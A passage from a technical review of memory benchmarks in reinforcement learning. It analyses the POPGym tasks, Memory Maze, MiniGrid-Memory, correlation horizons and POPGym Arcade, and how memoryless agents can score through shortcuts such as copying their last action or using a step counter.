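at each step, so moving right is better than standing still even after a mistake. The developers of AMAGO, a software library for agents with memory, made a similar change. According to UT Austin RPL's *amago.envs.builtin.tmaze*, their version alters the movement penalty to make the maze "(much) more sample efficient". If a change in how the maze rewards walking can speed up learning that much, some of the difficulty in the original has nothing to do with the cue.

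Other versions with the same name drop the walking penalty. The T-maze that Cherepanov and colleagues used for their million-step result gives a reward only at the correct goal. Their agent learned by imitation, so it didn't need the penalty to learn the route. For an agent that learns by trial and error, that reward rule would bring back the problem in Bakker's maze and raise the credit assignment length from 1 to roughly the length of the corridor, even though the agent still sees the cue at the start.

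## POPGym: recall tasks and agents without memory

*POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) is a library of 15 partially observable tasks, each with easy, medium and hard versions, and 13 networks to try on them. It includes card tasks in which the agent answers at almost every step, so a single episode can test its memory hundreds of times, whereas in a T-maze only one choice depends on the cue. Two of the networks have no memory, and on several tasks they matched or beat the networks with memory.

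Some POPGym tasks are mazes or board games, and others hide part of the state of a simple physical system. Morad and colleagues call several of the rest "diagnostic", meaning they should quickly reveal a particular memory design's strengths and weaknesses. The observations are short lists of numbers instead of images, so many of the networks train in under two hours on one consumer graphics card.

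### Four recall tasks

In Repeat First, the agent sees one of four values, which can be thought of as card suits, along with a marker that means "remember this". At every later step it sees a random suit without the marker, and it earns a reward each time it names the first suit. In Repeat Previous, it must name the suit it saw *k* steps ago, where *k* is fixed. In Autoencode, it watches a sequence of cards and then plays it back. In Count Recall, it sees a new card and a query at each turn, and must report how many times the queried value has appeared so far.

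| Task | How far back the answer depends on events | What the agent has to store | When the stored content changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat First | Up to 830 steps | One suit | Never |
| Repeat Previous | *k* steps | The last *k* suits, in order | At every step |
| Autoencode | 155 or up to 310 steps at the longest setting | About 156 suits, in order | With every card shown |
| Count Recall | The whole episode | One count for each value | One count at every step |

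A suit takes two bits to store, so Repeat First needs two bits and the longest Autoencode about 312. Count Recall shows why delay and capacity are different demands. The first card still affects the right answer hundreds of steps later, but the agent doesn't need to remember that card, only to have added one to a running total. The order of the cards doesn't affect that total. In the task list published with the POPGym software, dependence on order is "none" for Count Recall and Repeat First, and "strong" for the other two.

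Autoencode has two delays because the sources disagree about the order in which the agent must reproduce the cards. Morad and colleagues say it is the original order, while Ni and colleagues say it is the reverse. Ni and colleagues give the longest episode as 311 steps, which fits 156 cards with playback starting as the last card appears. If playback is in the original order, every card is due 155 steps after the agent saw it. If it is in reverse, the last card is due at once and the first card after 310 steps, so an agent with a very short memory could still get a few cards right.

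### Copying the last answer in Repeat First

An agent can solve Repeat First by copying its previous answer, as in the arrow task with unlocked buttons. If the marked card is a heart, the agent answers "hearts" at step 1 and repeats that answer at every later step. This is why Ni and colleagues give the task a policy memory length of 2. If the current observation includes the agent's last action, the agent needs no memory.

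The loophole therefore depends on whether the agent receives its previous action. Morad and colleagues write in a footnote that they consider the previous action part of the current observation. In the software, however, including it is optional. POPGym's *Environment Quickstart* explains how to add it and recommends also adding a flag for the first step, because the missing previous action would otherwise look like a real one. Agents in two studies of Repeat First can thus receive different inputs under the same task name.

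The published scores are strong evidence that the 2023 networks did receive their last action. Scores range from −1 to 1, and networks that learned nothing ended close to −0.5. That is what guessing would earn if a wrong answer costs as much as a right one pays:

¼ · 1 + ¾ · (−1) = −½.

On this reading, a score *s* means that the agent answered correctly a fraction (1 + *s*)/2 of the time. Without its last action, a memoryless network can name the marked card and then has to guess, which gives about −0.47 over a single 52-card deck. The memoryless network in the study averaged 0.489 on the easy version, or 74% correct. A network that saw only the last four steps did even better:

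| Network | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.489 | −0.389 | −0.355 |
| Last four steps only | 0.997 | −0.467 | −0.448 |
| Elman network | 1.000 | −0.468 | −0.464 |
| LSTM | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.275 |
| GRU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.940 |

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simplified LSTM. After step 4, the network with the four-step window no longer receives the first card, so it could score 0.997 only by getting the answer from its own earlier actions.

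Copying is a fragile form of storage, because the last answer is the only record of the card. If the agent slips once, it goes on repeating the wrong suit. Let ε be the probability of a slip at each step, with the three other suits equally likely. The probability that the answer is right *n* steps after the first card is then

¼ + ¾ · (1 − 4ε/3)^*n*.

With one slip per 100 steps, the average score is about 0.59 over 52 steps and −0.36 over 831. The memoryless network's averages are similar, at 0.489 on the easy version and −0.355 on the hard one. The comparison is rough, since each of the network's averages covers only three runs and those on the easy version differed widely. But slips are likely, because the scores come from training episodes, in which PPO randomly samples actions from the policy's probabilities.

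The four-step network scored near chance on the medium and hard versions, although the same copying rule would work there too. It probably never learned the rule on those versions, because copying helps only if the last answer was right, and early in training the answers are mostly guesses. Step 2 is an exception, because the agent can easily learn to name the marked card at step 1. But in an 831-step episode, almost all the training data would come from later steps, where copying seems no better than guessing.

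The GRU's 0.940 on the hard version is harder to interpret, because the GRU could be using its hidden state or copying its last action, which it also receives as input. The hidden state is the more likely explanation. An agent that relied entirely on copying could reach 0.940 over 831 steps only if it slipped about once in 13,000 answers. An agent that held the card internally would recover after each slip, so it could get 3% of its answers wrong and still score 0.940. An experimenter could test this directly by replacing the last action in the network's input with a random suit partway through the episode. An agent that copies would switch to the new suit and stay with it.

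### Repeat Previous: a queue of cards

In Repeat Previous, the last answer is of little use for finding the next one. Suppose *k* = 3 and the cards are heart, club, spade, diamond, heart. The right answer is "hearts" at step 4 and "clubs" at step 5. An agent that repeated its step 4 answer at step 5 would name the card that had just dropped out of the queue, which gives no information about the next answer.

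The agent has to store the last *k* suits, add the newest and discard the oldest at every step. A network with one stable state for each of the four suits can solve Repeat First, but a queue of *k* suits has 4^*k* possible contents, and the network has to move from one to another each time it sees a card. The results reflect this difference:

| Network | Repeat First, hard | Repeat Previous, medium | Repeat Previous, hard |
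|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.940 | −0.315 | −0.428 |
| IndRNN | 0.969 | −0.304 | −0.384 |
| Legendre Memory Unit | −0.406 | 0.789 | 0.191 |
| No memory | −0.355 | −0.486 | −0.486 |

The IndRNN is a recurrent network in which each hidden number feeds back only into itself. The Legendre Memory Unit keeps a compressed description of a sliding window, which Morad and colleagues set to 64 steps. This suits tasks in which the answer always lies the same number of steps back, but not Repeat First, where the first card leaves the window after 64 steps. A single ranking of these networks by "memory" would be misleading, since the order depends on whether the task requires holding one item for a long time or constantly updating a list.

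The memoryless network scored −0.320 on the easy version of Repeat Previous, which is 34% correct and clearly better than guessing. Access to its last action may have helped a little even here. Suppose the network names the current card a quarter of the time and otherwise copies its last answer. Sometimes it will name a card and then copy that answer for three steps. If the easy version has *k* = 3, the third copy is correct, and this happens often enough to raise the score from −0.5 to −0.34. This strategy helps less as *k* grows, and the memoryless network scored near chance on the medium version.

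### Autoencode and the doubt about PPO

Morad and colleagues observe that all 13 networks ended with nearly the same reward on Autoencode. They suspect that the cause is PPO, the learning algorithm they used throughout, rather than the networks' memories. On the hard version, every score fell between −0.489 and −0.448, barely better than guessing. Scores varied more on the easy version, where the GRU scored highest at −0.283 and the memoryless network scored −0.470. The GRU's score means 36% correct, as if it had remembered one card in seven and guessed the rest.

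Near-equal scores close to chance could result from PPO or from a task that is too hard for all 13 memories. The longest sequence has about 156 suits, and Morad and colleagues limited every network's memory to 256 numbers. That is enough space in principle, but the network would have to learn to store the suits very efficiently. Training the same networks on recorded card sequences with the right answers supplied would help separate the two explanations, as it would for Memory Length in bsuite. If the networks still failed, PPO could not be the whole explanation.

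### The 2023 comparison and later results

The full study covered 13 networks on 45 task versions, with three runs of each combination, or over 1,700 runs in total. Most runs lasted 15 million steps. Morad and colleagues averaged the episode reward within each training epoch (one round of collecting data and updating the network) and scored each run by its best epoch, which biases every figure somewhat upward.

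The GRU had the highest average over all tasks (0.349), followed by the IndRNN (0.259), the LSTM (0.255) and the Elman network (0.249). The Elman network's result is surprising because Bakker's version had failed on much shorter corridors than the LSTM. Morad and colleagues report that vanishing gradients did not affect their training. Most of the newer designs did worse than these older recurrent networks, although they had beaten LSTMs and GRUs by a wide margin in supervised learning.

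S4D, a state space model, had the worst average, −0.180. It often crashed because its weights grew without limit, and Morad and colleagues suggest that it may need more tuning. The crashes don't show that state space models in general do badly on memory tasks. Lu and colleagues' S5, another state space model, got a perfect median score on Memory Length in the same year.

Several choices limit what the ranking means:

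- Morad and colleagues found their training settings by trial and error on Repeat First and Repeat Previous, so the settings may suit those two tasks better than the others.
- The limit of 256 stored numbers left some designs, including two simplified forms of attention, with relatively few learned weights. Morad and colleagues defend the limit on the grounds that a larger store would let these designs keep every observation without compressing anything.
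- The study did not include a standard Transformer, so it has no bearing on Ni and colleagues' comparison of Transformers with LSTMs.

The ranking is now mainly of historical interest. Samsami and colleagues reported in 2024 that their R2I agent set a new state of the art on POPGym. Cherepanov and colleagues tested RATE, their Transformer with memory vectors, on 48 POPGym tasks and report that it consistently outperformed strong baselines across their memory tests. RATE learns from recorded episodes, so its results don't depend on PPO. They also can't be compared directly with the 2023 scores, because the recordings supply examples that the 2023 agents had to find for themselves.

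RATE's inputs also leave the copying loophole open, and they add a second one. At each step, the network receives its past actions and the reward still to come. In agents of this type, that number is usually a target for the total reward minus the rewards collected so far, so the change in it shows whether the last answer was right. An agent could then solve Repeat First by trial and error within the episode, keeping the last answer if it was right and otherwise trying the next suit. It would find the suit after at most three wrong answers, even if it had never seen the first card.

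### What a network can do with only a clock

One of the two networks without memory receives only the current observation, which includes the last action. The other also receives the current step number. Morad and colleagues call this second network the positional MLP and recommend it as a standard baseline. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network with no recurrence.) Comparing an agent's score with the positional MLP's shows how much of the agent's score could come from the step number.

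A clock gives a memoryless policy no information about a random cue, unless the policy can make the time it reaches the choice depend on the cue. In the arrow task, the clock reads 11 at the question mark whichever way the arrow pointed, so a memoryless policy still scores 50%.

A clock does help when the right answer tends to change over time, as in Count Recall:

| Network | Easy | Medium | Hard |
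|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | −0.847 | −0.907 | −0.867 |
| Clock only | −0.409 | −0.519 | −0.470 |
| GRU | 0.177 | −0.528 | −0.475 |
| LSTM | 0.509 | −0.538 | −0.478 |

If *v* values are equally common, each has come up about *t*/*v* times after *t* cards. With four values, "ten" is a sensible guess for the count of any value after 40 cards. An agent can make this guess without remembering any of the cards.

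On the medium and hard versions, none of the memory networks scored higher than the clock-only network, so the scores don't indicate that any of them kept track of individual counts. Without the clock-only row, these results would look like evidence of memory, because the GRU and LSTM scored far above the plain memoryless network. On the easy version, the LSTM clearly did keep track of individual counts.

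In POPGym's version of the game Battleship, the agent fires at squares on a board it can't see and is penalized for hitting the same square twice. The clock-only network scored highest on the easy version, with −0.226 compared with −0.287 for the best memory network. An agent with a clock can fire at square 1 at step 1, square 2 at step 2 and so on, which avoids repeats without any record of earlier shots. The plain memoryless network can also avoid repeats, because each observation contains the position of the last shot, so it can always aim at the next square. It also beat several of the memory networks.

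The clock-only network nearly solved the easy version of Stateless Cartpole, a pole-balancing task that hides half of the physical state. Morad and colleagues call this entirely unexpected, since the time alone is not enough to work out the hidden state. One possible explanation is that every episode starts with the pole almost upright and still, so the pole tends to move in similar ways at similar times, which the clock helps the network predict. With random noise in the observations, the clock helped little on the easy version (0.537, compared with 0.515 without it).

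The sources also disagree about what this task hides. Morad and colleagues write that it hides positions, so the agent has to add up velocities from the start of the episode. Ni and colleagues write that it hides velocities, which an agent can recover from two successive positions. The sample output in POPGym's guide supports Ni and colleagues, because the environment is called "position only" and the two numbers shown match the positions in the usual listing of the full state. So does the score of the network with a four-step window, which reached 0.989 even on the hard version. That would be difficult if the network had to add up velocities over a whole episode. The task therefore needs very little memory, however long its episodes are.

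### Why memoryless agents did well in mazes

POPGym has two maze tasks, both with a new random maze in each episode. Labyrinth Explore rewards the agent for each new square it reaches, and Labyrinth Escape rewards it for finding the way out. In both, the agent sees only the squares next to it. The plain memoryless network had the highest score on almost all versions of these tasks, even though remembering visited squares would seem to help an agent avoid going back to them. On the hard version of Labyrinth Explore, it scored 0.858, while the LSTM scored −0.206.

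Morad and colleagues attribute this to wall following. A person who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually visit every part of a maze that has no loops. On a grid, an agent that has just moved north can follow the wall on its left by trying west, then north, then east, and turning back south only if those are all blocked. It needs to know which squares around it are open and which way it last moved, and its current observation and last action provide both.

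A strict wall-follower may circle forever in a maze with loops, but an agent that acts partly at random will eventually break out. Morad and colleagues also cite a 1978 proof that an agent can explore any other maze completely while storing no more than two past locations.

Unlike the road-sign robot, an agent in POPGym's mazes has no cue to record, and following the wall is simply a good way to search.

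The scores don't show that the network followed walls, or that memory is useless in these mazes. The clock-only network scored −0.018 on the hard version of Labyrinth Explore, although it could have matched the memoryless network by ignoring the clock. Extra input can evidently make these tasks harder to learn, and the memory networks may have done badly for the same reason. Still, the results support a practical conclusion from Morad and colleagues. If a new memory design does well only in mazes, its advantage may come from having more trainable weights, and readers should expect at least a comparison with a memoryless network. They suggest adding a question that requires recall, such as how many rooms a house has.

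### Memory Maze: a maze that rewards recall

A navigation task can depend more on memory if the agent has to find the same places repeatedly and quickly. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduces Memory Maze, a task built on this principle. The agent has a first-person view of a random maze containing three to six coloured objects. The colour of the image's border indicates which object to find. Touching that object earns a reward of 1, and the border then changes to another random colour. The walls and objects stay in place for the whole episode, which lasts 1,000 to 4,000 steps depending on the size of the maze.

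An agent without memory can still find each object, but it has to search every time, while an agent that remembers the maze can take the shortest path. Because the score is the number of objects found in a fixed time, wall following earns some reward but not a high score. Random starting positions sometimes place the agent near the right object, so it can learn early that touching objects earns reward and develop its memory later.

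Pasukonis and colleagues compared agents with a human player and with an "oracle", a program that knows the full layout from the start and always takes the shortest path:

| Player | Smallest maze, 1,000 steps | Second-smallest maze, 2,000 steps | Largest maze, 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 34.8 | 58.0 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA, an LSTM agent | 23.4 | 28.2 | Far below the human |

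In the second-smallest maze, the human needed about 45 steps per object and the LSTM agent about 71. The human scores come from one person, who played ten episodes in each size of maze. That person collected rewards faster as each episode went on, which is good evidence that learning the layout helped. Samsami and colleagues later reported that R2I outperformed humans in Memory Maze.

The task is nearly the reverse of Repeat First in memory length. According to Ni and colleagues, its reward memory length is 1, because the reward depends only on whether the agent has just touched the object of the indicated colour. But the best policy may need memory of almost the entire episode, since a corridor seen at the start can be part of the shortest path much later.

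Memory Maze is less suitable for measuring an exact delay. The experimenter sets the size of the maze, but the time since the agent last saw an object depends on the random targets and the agent's route. An agent that passes the same object every 100 steps can refresh its memory each time, so a high score after 4,000 steps doesn't mean it remembered anything for 4,000 steps.

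## MiniGrid-Memory: how context length changes what is tested

In MiniGrid-Memory, as in Memory Maze, the time between seeing something and needing it depends on the agent's route. The task is much simpler, though, because the agent has only one object to remember and one choice that depends on it. Cherepanov and colleagues use it to argue that the same memory task tests different abilities depending on the agent's context length, the number of past steps the network receives directly.

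### A room, a corridor and two objects

MiniGrid is a library of small gridworlds. In its memory task, as described on the Farama Foundation's official page, *Memory*, an agent starts in a small room containing an object and then goes through a narrow hallway to a split. An object stands at each end of the split, and one of them matches the object in the room. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) describes a version in which the object to remember is a green key or a green ball, and the hallway has a new random length in each episode.

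Reaching either object ends the episode, but only the matching one earns a reward, so an agent that guesses succeeds half the time. Moving forward one square takes one step, as does each left or right turn.

The sources differ on where the agent starts. Farama Foundation puts it in the room, and *Maze Learning using a Hyperdimensional Predictive Processing Cognitive Architecture* (2022) has it start facing the object, so it must turn around to leave. Cherepanov and colleagues place it at a random point in the corridor, so it must first go to the room to see the cue. Their version therefore resembles the Active T-Maze, and Ni and colleagues also classify the task that way.

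The size of the agent's view, 7 by 7 squares by default, also matters. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, call the cue trivial to observe at that size. They cut the view to 3 by 3, as Cherepanov and colleagues also did, so that the agent has to go and look for the cue.

### Episode length and the delay an agent experiences

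Episodes can last up to 1,445 steps in the 17-by-17 version and 845 in the 13-by-13 version. These limits equal 5 · 17² and 5 · 13², so they seem to come from the area of the grid and not from any intended delay. Experimenters can change the limit. In their work on RATE, Cherepanov and colleagues used a limit of 95 steps on a 41-by-41 grid, where the formula would give 8,405.

Ni and colleagues estimate that an optimal policy needs a memory of at most 51 steps in the 17-by-17 version. In the worst case, the agent crosses the horizontal corridor to see the cue, crosses back, and then follows the vertical corridor to an object. Each of these three stretches is at most 17 squares long, which gives the bound of 51. The bound is loose, because the agent has to remember the cue only during the single crossing from the room to the split. The reward memory length can still be 1,445, because an agent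 can see the cue at the start and reach an object at the last possible step.

The layout sets a nominal delay, which is the number of steps an agent takes if it walks straight from the cue to the choice. The actual delay runs from when the agent last sees the cue to when it chooses. This example assumes a corridor 12 squares long and ignores turns. A correct choice at step *t* earns 1 − 0.9 · *t*/*T*, where the step limit *T* is 1,445 here.

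| What the agent does | Length of episode | Experienced delay | Reward if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks once and walks straight to the split | 12 | 12 | 0.99 |
| Looks at the cue for 1,400 steps, then walks straight | 1,412 | 12 | 0.12 |
| Looks once, then wanders in the corridor for 300 steps | 312 | 312 | 0.81 |

The agent with the longest episode faces one of the shortest delays. An experimenter can measure the experienced delay by recording the last step at which the cue was in view. But the agent's own behaviour determines that delay, so a drop in success at long delays wouldn't prove forgetting. An agent that wanders for 300 steps may be failing for a reason other than memory.

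The reward also reflects both memory and speed. With a limit of 95 steps, an agent that guesses after 20 steps earns 0.41 on average, while one that remembers the cue but takes 60 steps earns 0.43. With a limit of 1,445, the same two agents earn 0.49 and 0.96. Under either limit, the first agent succeeds 50% of the time and the second 100%, so the success rate measures memory better than the average reward does.

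### Chance scores without forgetting

Malegaonkar and colleagues trained several networks on the 13-by-13 version with the small view, using PPO and ten seeds for each network. Success earned a reward of 1, however long it took. The GRU, the LSTM and RetNet, a relative of the Transformer that can run as a recurrent network, all averaged between 0.49 and 0.50. Because a timeout counts as a failure, these agents most likely walked to an object in almost every episode and guessed which one was correct.

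Adding a bonus for observations unlike those the agent had already seen in the same episode raised the average scores of these three networks by 0.42 to 0.48, and every run reached at least 0.68. The bonus was calculated from the agent's observations, without the network's hidden state, and the memory design stayed the same. All three networks could therefore carry the cue to the split, and their earlier scores at chance didn't reflect a limit on how long they could remember. Another network, Mamba-2, learned to score above chance without the bonus and gained nothing measurable from it.

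An agent can succeed without storing the cue in any recognizable form. The agent in *Semantic HELM* (2023), which remembers what it sees as words, learned the 11-by-11 version. It stored the wrong words for the two objects, but the words differed from each other, which is enough for a two-way choice. The same study used six other MiniGrid tasks that hide part of the grid, and a memoryless policy can solve all of them. A high average score across MiniGrid tasks is therefore little evidence of memory.

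### Correlation horizons and the context memory border

Cherepanov and colleagues set out their framework in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, which they first posted in December 2024 and later revised. It starts from pairs, each made up of an event and a later decision that depends on it. If an event begins at step *t*ₑ and ends Δ*t* steps later, and the agent needs it at step *t*ᵣ, the correlation horizon of the pair is

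ξ = *t*ᵣ − *t*ₑ − Δ*t* + 1.

In the arrow task, the event lasts one step, so Δ*t* = 0 and ξ = 11 − 1 + 1 = 11, which equals the policy memory length of an agent that solves the task with locked buttons.

Let *K* be the agent's context length. A decision tests short-term memory if ξ ≤ *K* and long-term memory if ξ > *K*. So recalling an event from 1,000 steps ago takes only short-term memory if the context covers 1,500 steps, but recalling one from five steps ago takes long-term memory if the context covers three.

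A task can contain several pairs with different horizons. Its context memory border is one less than the shortest of them:

border = min ξ − 1.

If an agent's context length is at or below the border, the event is never in its context window when the agent needs it, so the task tests only long-term memory. If the context length is at least the longest horizon, the task tests only short-term memory. For context lengths between these two values, the task tests both.

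Take a task with two questions, one about an event 10 steps back and one about an event 40 steps back. The horizons are 11 and 41, because the count includes the current step, and the border is 10. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the agent makes perfect use of its window but stores nothing beyond it:

| Context length | Event 10 steps back | Event 40 steps back | Memory tested | Average score |
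|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Outside the window | Outside | Long-term only | 50% |
| 20 | Inside | Outside | Both | 75% |
| 50 | Inside | Inside | Short-term only | 100% |

The 75% score could come from an agent with no long-term memory or from one that remembers both events imperfectly. Scoring the two questions separately would distinguish these cases.

Cherepanov and colleagues estimated horizons for a range of published tasks. For tasks with a corridor, *L* is its length:

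| Task | Correlation horizons | Context memory border |
|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | *L* + 1 | *L* |
| MiniGrid-Memory, fixed corridor | *L* + 1 | *L* |
| MiniGrid-Memory, varied corridor | 7 to *L* + 1 | 6 |
| Repeat Previous, hard | 65 | 64 |
| Memory Maze, smallest | 28 to 1,000 | 27 |
| Autoencode, easy | 2 to 104 | 1 |

A context window of two or more steps covers part of Autoencode, so the task's total score can't isolate long-term memory for most Transformers. The score on Repeat Previous can isolate it because every answer lies the same distance back.

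Using the border requires a judgement about which pairs to count. In MiniGrid-Memory, an agent also makes many decisions that depend only on what it currently sees, such as turning when a wall blocks its way. If each of these counted as a pair with a horizon of 1, the border would be zero and no context length would isolate long-term memory. Cherepanov and colleagues sensibly count only the cue and the final choice, but the definition doesn't exclude the others.

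### What the experiments found

Cherepanov and colleagues tested SAC-GPT-2, a Transformer agent from Ni and colleagues, on MiniGrid-Memory with a context length of either 22 or 14 steps. In one version of the task, the corridor length was always 21, which gave a horizon of 22. In the other, the length varied and the horizon ranged from 7 to 22. They ran each agent three times and tested it on 100 seeds of the task.

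When the corridor length varied, the agent had a high success rate with context windows of both 14 and 22 steps. With a fixed corridor, it succeeded with the 22-step window but failed with the 14-step one. Many of the varied corridors were short enough for the cue to stay inside the 14-step window, so a researcher who tested only on those corridors would have wrongly concluded that the agent could remember a cue from outside it.

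If the 16 possible horizons are equally common, half of them fit into 14 steps. An agent that answers perfectly in those episodes and guesses in the others succeeds in

½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 75%

of episodes. A higher rate would need another explanation. The agent receives its own past actions, for example, so it could mark the cue with an extra turn in the corridor and repeat the mark before it leaves the window. Success rates for each corridor length would help here, because an agent that relies on its window alone should drop from near 100% to 50% once the horizon passes 14.

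The agent is almost logically guaranteed to fail with the fixed corridor, because its network no longer receives the cue when it has to choose. The result is more useful for showing how to set up the test than for learning about this agent.

The success with a 22-step window depends on wasting no steps after the last look at the cue, since one wasted step raises the experienced horizon to 23 and the cue drops out of the window. The border is therefore more dependable for long-term memory than for short-term memory. A cue that lies outside the window on the shortest route lies outside it on every route, because wandering can only lengthen the delay. However, wandering can push out a cue that lies inside the window on the shortest route.

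In a second experiment, Cherepanov and colleagues tested DQN-GPT-2 and DTQN, two Transformer agents that learn the values of actions, on the Passive T-Maze, Autoencode and Repeat Previous. They varied both the context length and the horizon. Scores were high when the horizon fit within the context and fell sharply otherwise. Because the same agent can pass or fail depending on these two numbers, a claim that it "has memory" means little unless researchers report both.

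In the third experiment, a Decision Transformer and an LSTM learned the T-maze by imitation, and the results followed the same pattern as the T-maze tests in the RATE study. The Decision Transformer failed on corridors longer than its window. The LSTM carried the cue well beyond its training lengths when these were short, but collapsed after training on 600 steps or more. Testing only at the training lengths would have made the Decision Transformer look better at remembering, since it scored 100% after training on 300 steps while the LSTM scored 87%. Which agent is better depends on whether the user can train it on corridors as long as those it will have to handle.

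### Recurrent networks: the same result under two labels

Cherepanov and colleagues assign an LSTM a context length of 1, so any cue from an earlier step lies outside its context. Every success therefore counts as long-term memory, even over a delay of two steps. Ni and colleagues assign it an unbounded context, under which the same successes would count as short-term memory.

Papers also use conflicting labels for Transformers' memory. Ni and colleagues concluded from their 1,500-step T-maze that Transformers improve long-term memory. But they had set the context length to the full episode, so by Cherepanov and colleagues' definitions the experiment tested only short-term memory.

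A context length of 1 is useful because it separates what a network receives from what it must store. In the T-maze comparison, only the LSTM coped with corridors longer than those in training, which shows why this separation matters.

Ni and colleagues need the other convention because they use context length to describe what an action can depend on. In their definitions, a policy's memory length can't exceed its context length, and a policy with a context length of 1 is memoryless. An LSTM that solves the arrow task has a memory length of 11, so assigning it a context length of 1 would contradict both statements.

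The narrower count has a difficulty of its own with state space models such as S5. Their hidden state follows the rule *x*ₙ = *A* · *x*ₙ₋₁ + *B* · *u*ₙ. If the state starts at zero, substituting the rule into itself gives

*x*ₙ = *B* · *u*ₙ + *A* · *B* · *u*ₙ₋₁ + *A*² · *B* · *u*ₙ₋₂ + … + *A*ⁿ⁻¹ · *B* · *u*₁.

A computer can therefore update the state one step at a time or calculate it from all the inputs at once, as a filter over the whole episode, with identical results. Yet Cherepanov and colleagues class state space models as long-term memory and fixed-width filters as short-term memory. For an episode of limited length, the label depends on how the programmer arranges the calculation, even though the policy behaves the same either way.

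How far back a recurrent agent learns to remember often depends on the length of the sequences it is trained on. Neither a context length of 1 nor an unlimited one predicts this. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes the standard practice as training on sequences of fixed length, then carrying the hidden state through the whole episode in tests. In bsuite's Memory Length, the LSTM agent's success ended at 30 steps because its training signal reached back only that far. A clearer report would give the number of steps the network receives at each decision, the length of its training sequences, and the longest delay at which its choice still depends on the cue.

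Counting everything a hidden state contributes as long-term memory is also risky because the state may supply something other than a past event. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) examined a related gridworld in which an agent has 32 steps to pick up a red ball that is often out of view. An LSTM beat a smaller memoryless network by 25 percentage points. A memoryless network of the same size as the LSTM came within 3.3 points of it when also given the current step number, while extra size without the step number brought no measurable gain. An LSTM with its state erased at every step came within about 5 points when given the step number. Most of the apparent advantage of memory therefore came from tracking the current time step.

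This problem affects MiniGrid-Memory less if researchers report success rates. The step number alone doesn't indicate which object was in the room, so it can't raise the success rate above 50%. It could still help an agent finish faster and so earn a higher average reward.

### Treating memory and credit assignment as one

Cherepanov and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish memory from credit assignment. They reason that both link events separated in time, and that a general definition of memory as retaining information and recalling it later covers both. The two are hard to separate in learning. Ni and colleagues, who define a length for each, acknowledge that an agent learns what to remember from later rewards, and that crediting an earlier action requires some record of it.

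The combined definition works well for a cue that the agent sees whatever it does, but less well for one it has to fetch, because the correlation horizon starts only when the agent sees the cue. In the Passive T-Maze with an episode of 250 steps, the horizon is 250. In the active version it is 249, because the agent sees the cue one step later. With the full episode as context, both count as short-term memory tests of almost the same difficulty, but the Transformers of Ni and colleagues solved the passive version and failed the active one.

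Malegaonkar and colleagues improved performance with an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for seeing new things, and this supports the same conclusion. Under the combined definition, an LSTM that scores 50% in MiniGrid-Memory lacks long-term memory, which would suggest improving its memory design rather than rewarding exploration. An experimenter can check whether an agent fails because it never looks at the cue by starting some test episodes in the room, with the object in view and the same corridor ahead. The correlation horizon stays the same, so an agent that succeeds only from this starting point can remember the cue but hasn't learned to go and look at it.

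## POPGym Arcade: the same games with and without hidden information

An agent that scores at chance on a memory task may have forgotten the cue, or it may never have learned the game. To check, researchers can train the same kind of agent on a version that keeps all the necessary information on the screen. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built ten small video games for this comparison. Each game has one version that shows everything the agent needs and another that hides part of it. They also measured which earlier observations affect a trained agent's decisions, and found that agents often depend on old images that no longer matter.

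### One set of rules, two pictures

The agent receives a colour image and has five actions: four directions and a button. Both versions of a game track its full state and update it by the same rules. They differ only in how they draw that state, so one network can play either version, and an experimenter can switch between them during an episode.

| Game | What the hidden version leaves out | What the agent has to keep |
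|---|---|---|
| Battleship | Results of earlier shots, except under the cursor | Which squares it has hit or missed |
| Minesweeper | Numbers on uncovered squares, except under the cursor | The numbers and their positions |
| Navigator | Treasure and explosives, after the first step | Their positions and its own moves |
| Count Recall | Earlier cards | A count for each card value |
| Autoencode | The cards to play back in reverse | The whole sequence |
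| Breakout | The ball on its way down, and the tail that shows its speed | The ball's recent path |
| Skittles | Each falling block, in a random half of the images | Where the blocks are |
| Tetris | Blocks that have landed | The shape of the pile |
| CartPole | Cart and pole after the first step, but not their speeds | A running estimate of position |
| NoisyPole | The same as CartPole, with random disturbances | The same |

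The visible version of Battleship still hides the ships, but it shows the result of every shot so far, so earlier images add no information.

The comparison is fair only if the best possible score is the same in both versions. Wang and colleagues argue, game by game, that an agent that remembered all its observations could work out what is hidden. For Skittles this is only approximately true. A block takes 11 steps to reach the agent, so it almost certainly appears at least once on the way down, but it has a 1 in 8 chance of staying invisible for its first three steps. Even an agent with perfect memory may therefore have less time to avoid the block than it would with nothing hidden.

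### Observability gap and memory bias

The two main measures use three scores, each the average total reward of an agent trained on the version in question:

- *V*₀: a memoryless agent on the visible version
- *V*: an agent with memory on the visible version
- *H*: the same design with memory on the hidden version

The observability gap is what the agent with memory loses when the game hides information:

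gap = *V* − *H*.

The memory bias is the change in score from adding memory to an agent that doesn't need it:

bias = *V* − *V*₀.

A negative bias means that memory made the agent worse, perhaps because the larger network is harder to train. The bias can also be positive, if the extra weights help with something other than remembering. Together, the two definitions give

*H* = *V*₀ + bias − gap.

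Two agents can therefore get the same score on the hidden version for different reasons, as in this example with invented scores:

| | *V*₀ | *V* | *H* | Memory bias | Observability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Agent B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.05 |

Agents A and B would both score 0.50 on an ordinary memory benchmark. Agent A plays the fully visible game almost as well as a memoryless agent, but loses a third of its score when it has to remember. Agent B plays badly even when everything is visible, and hiding information changes its score little.

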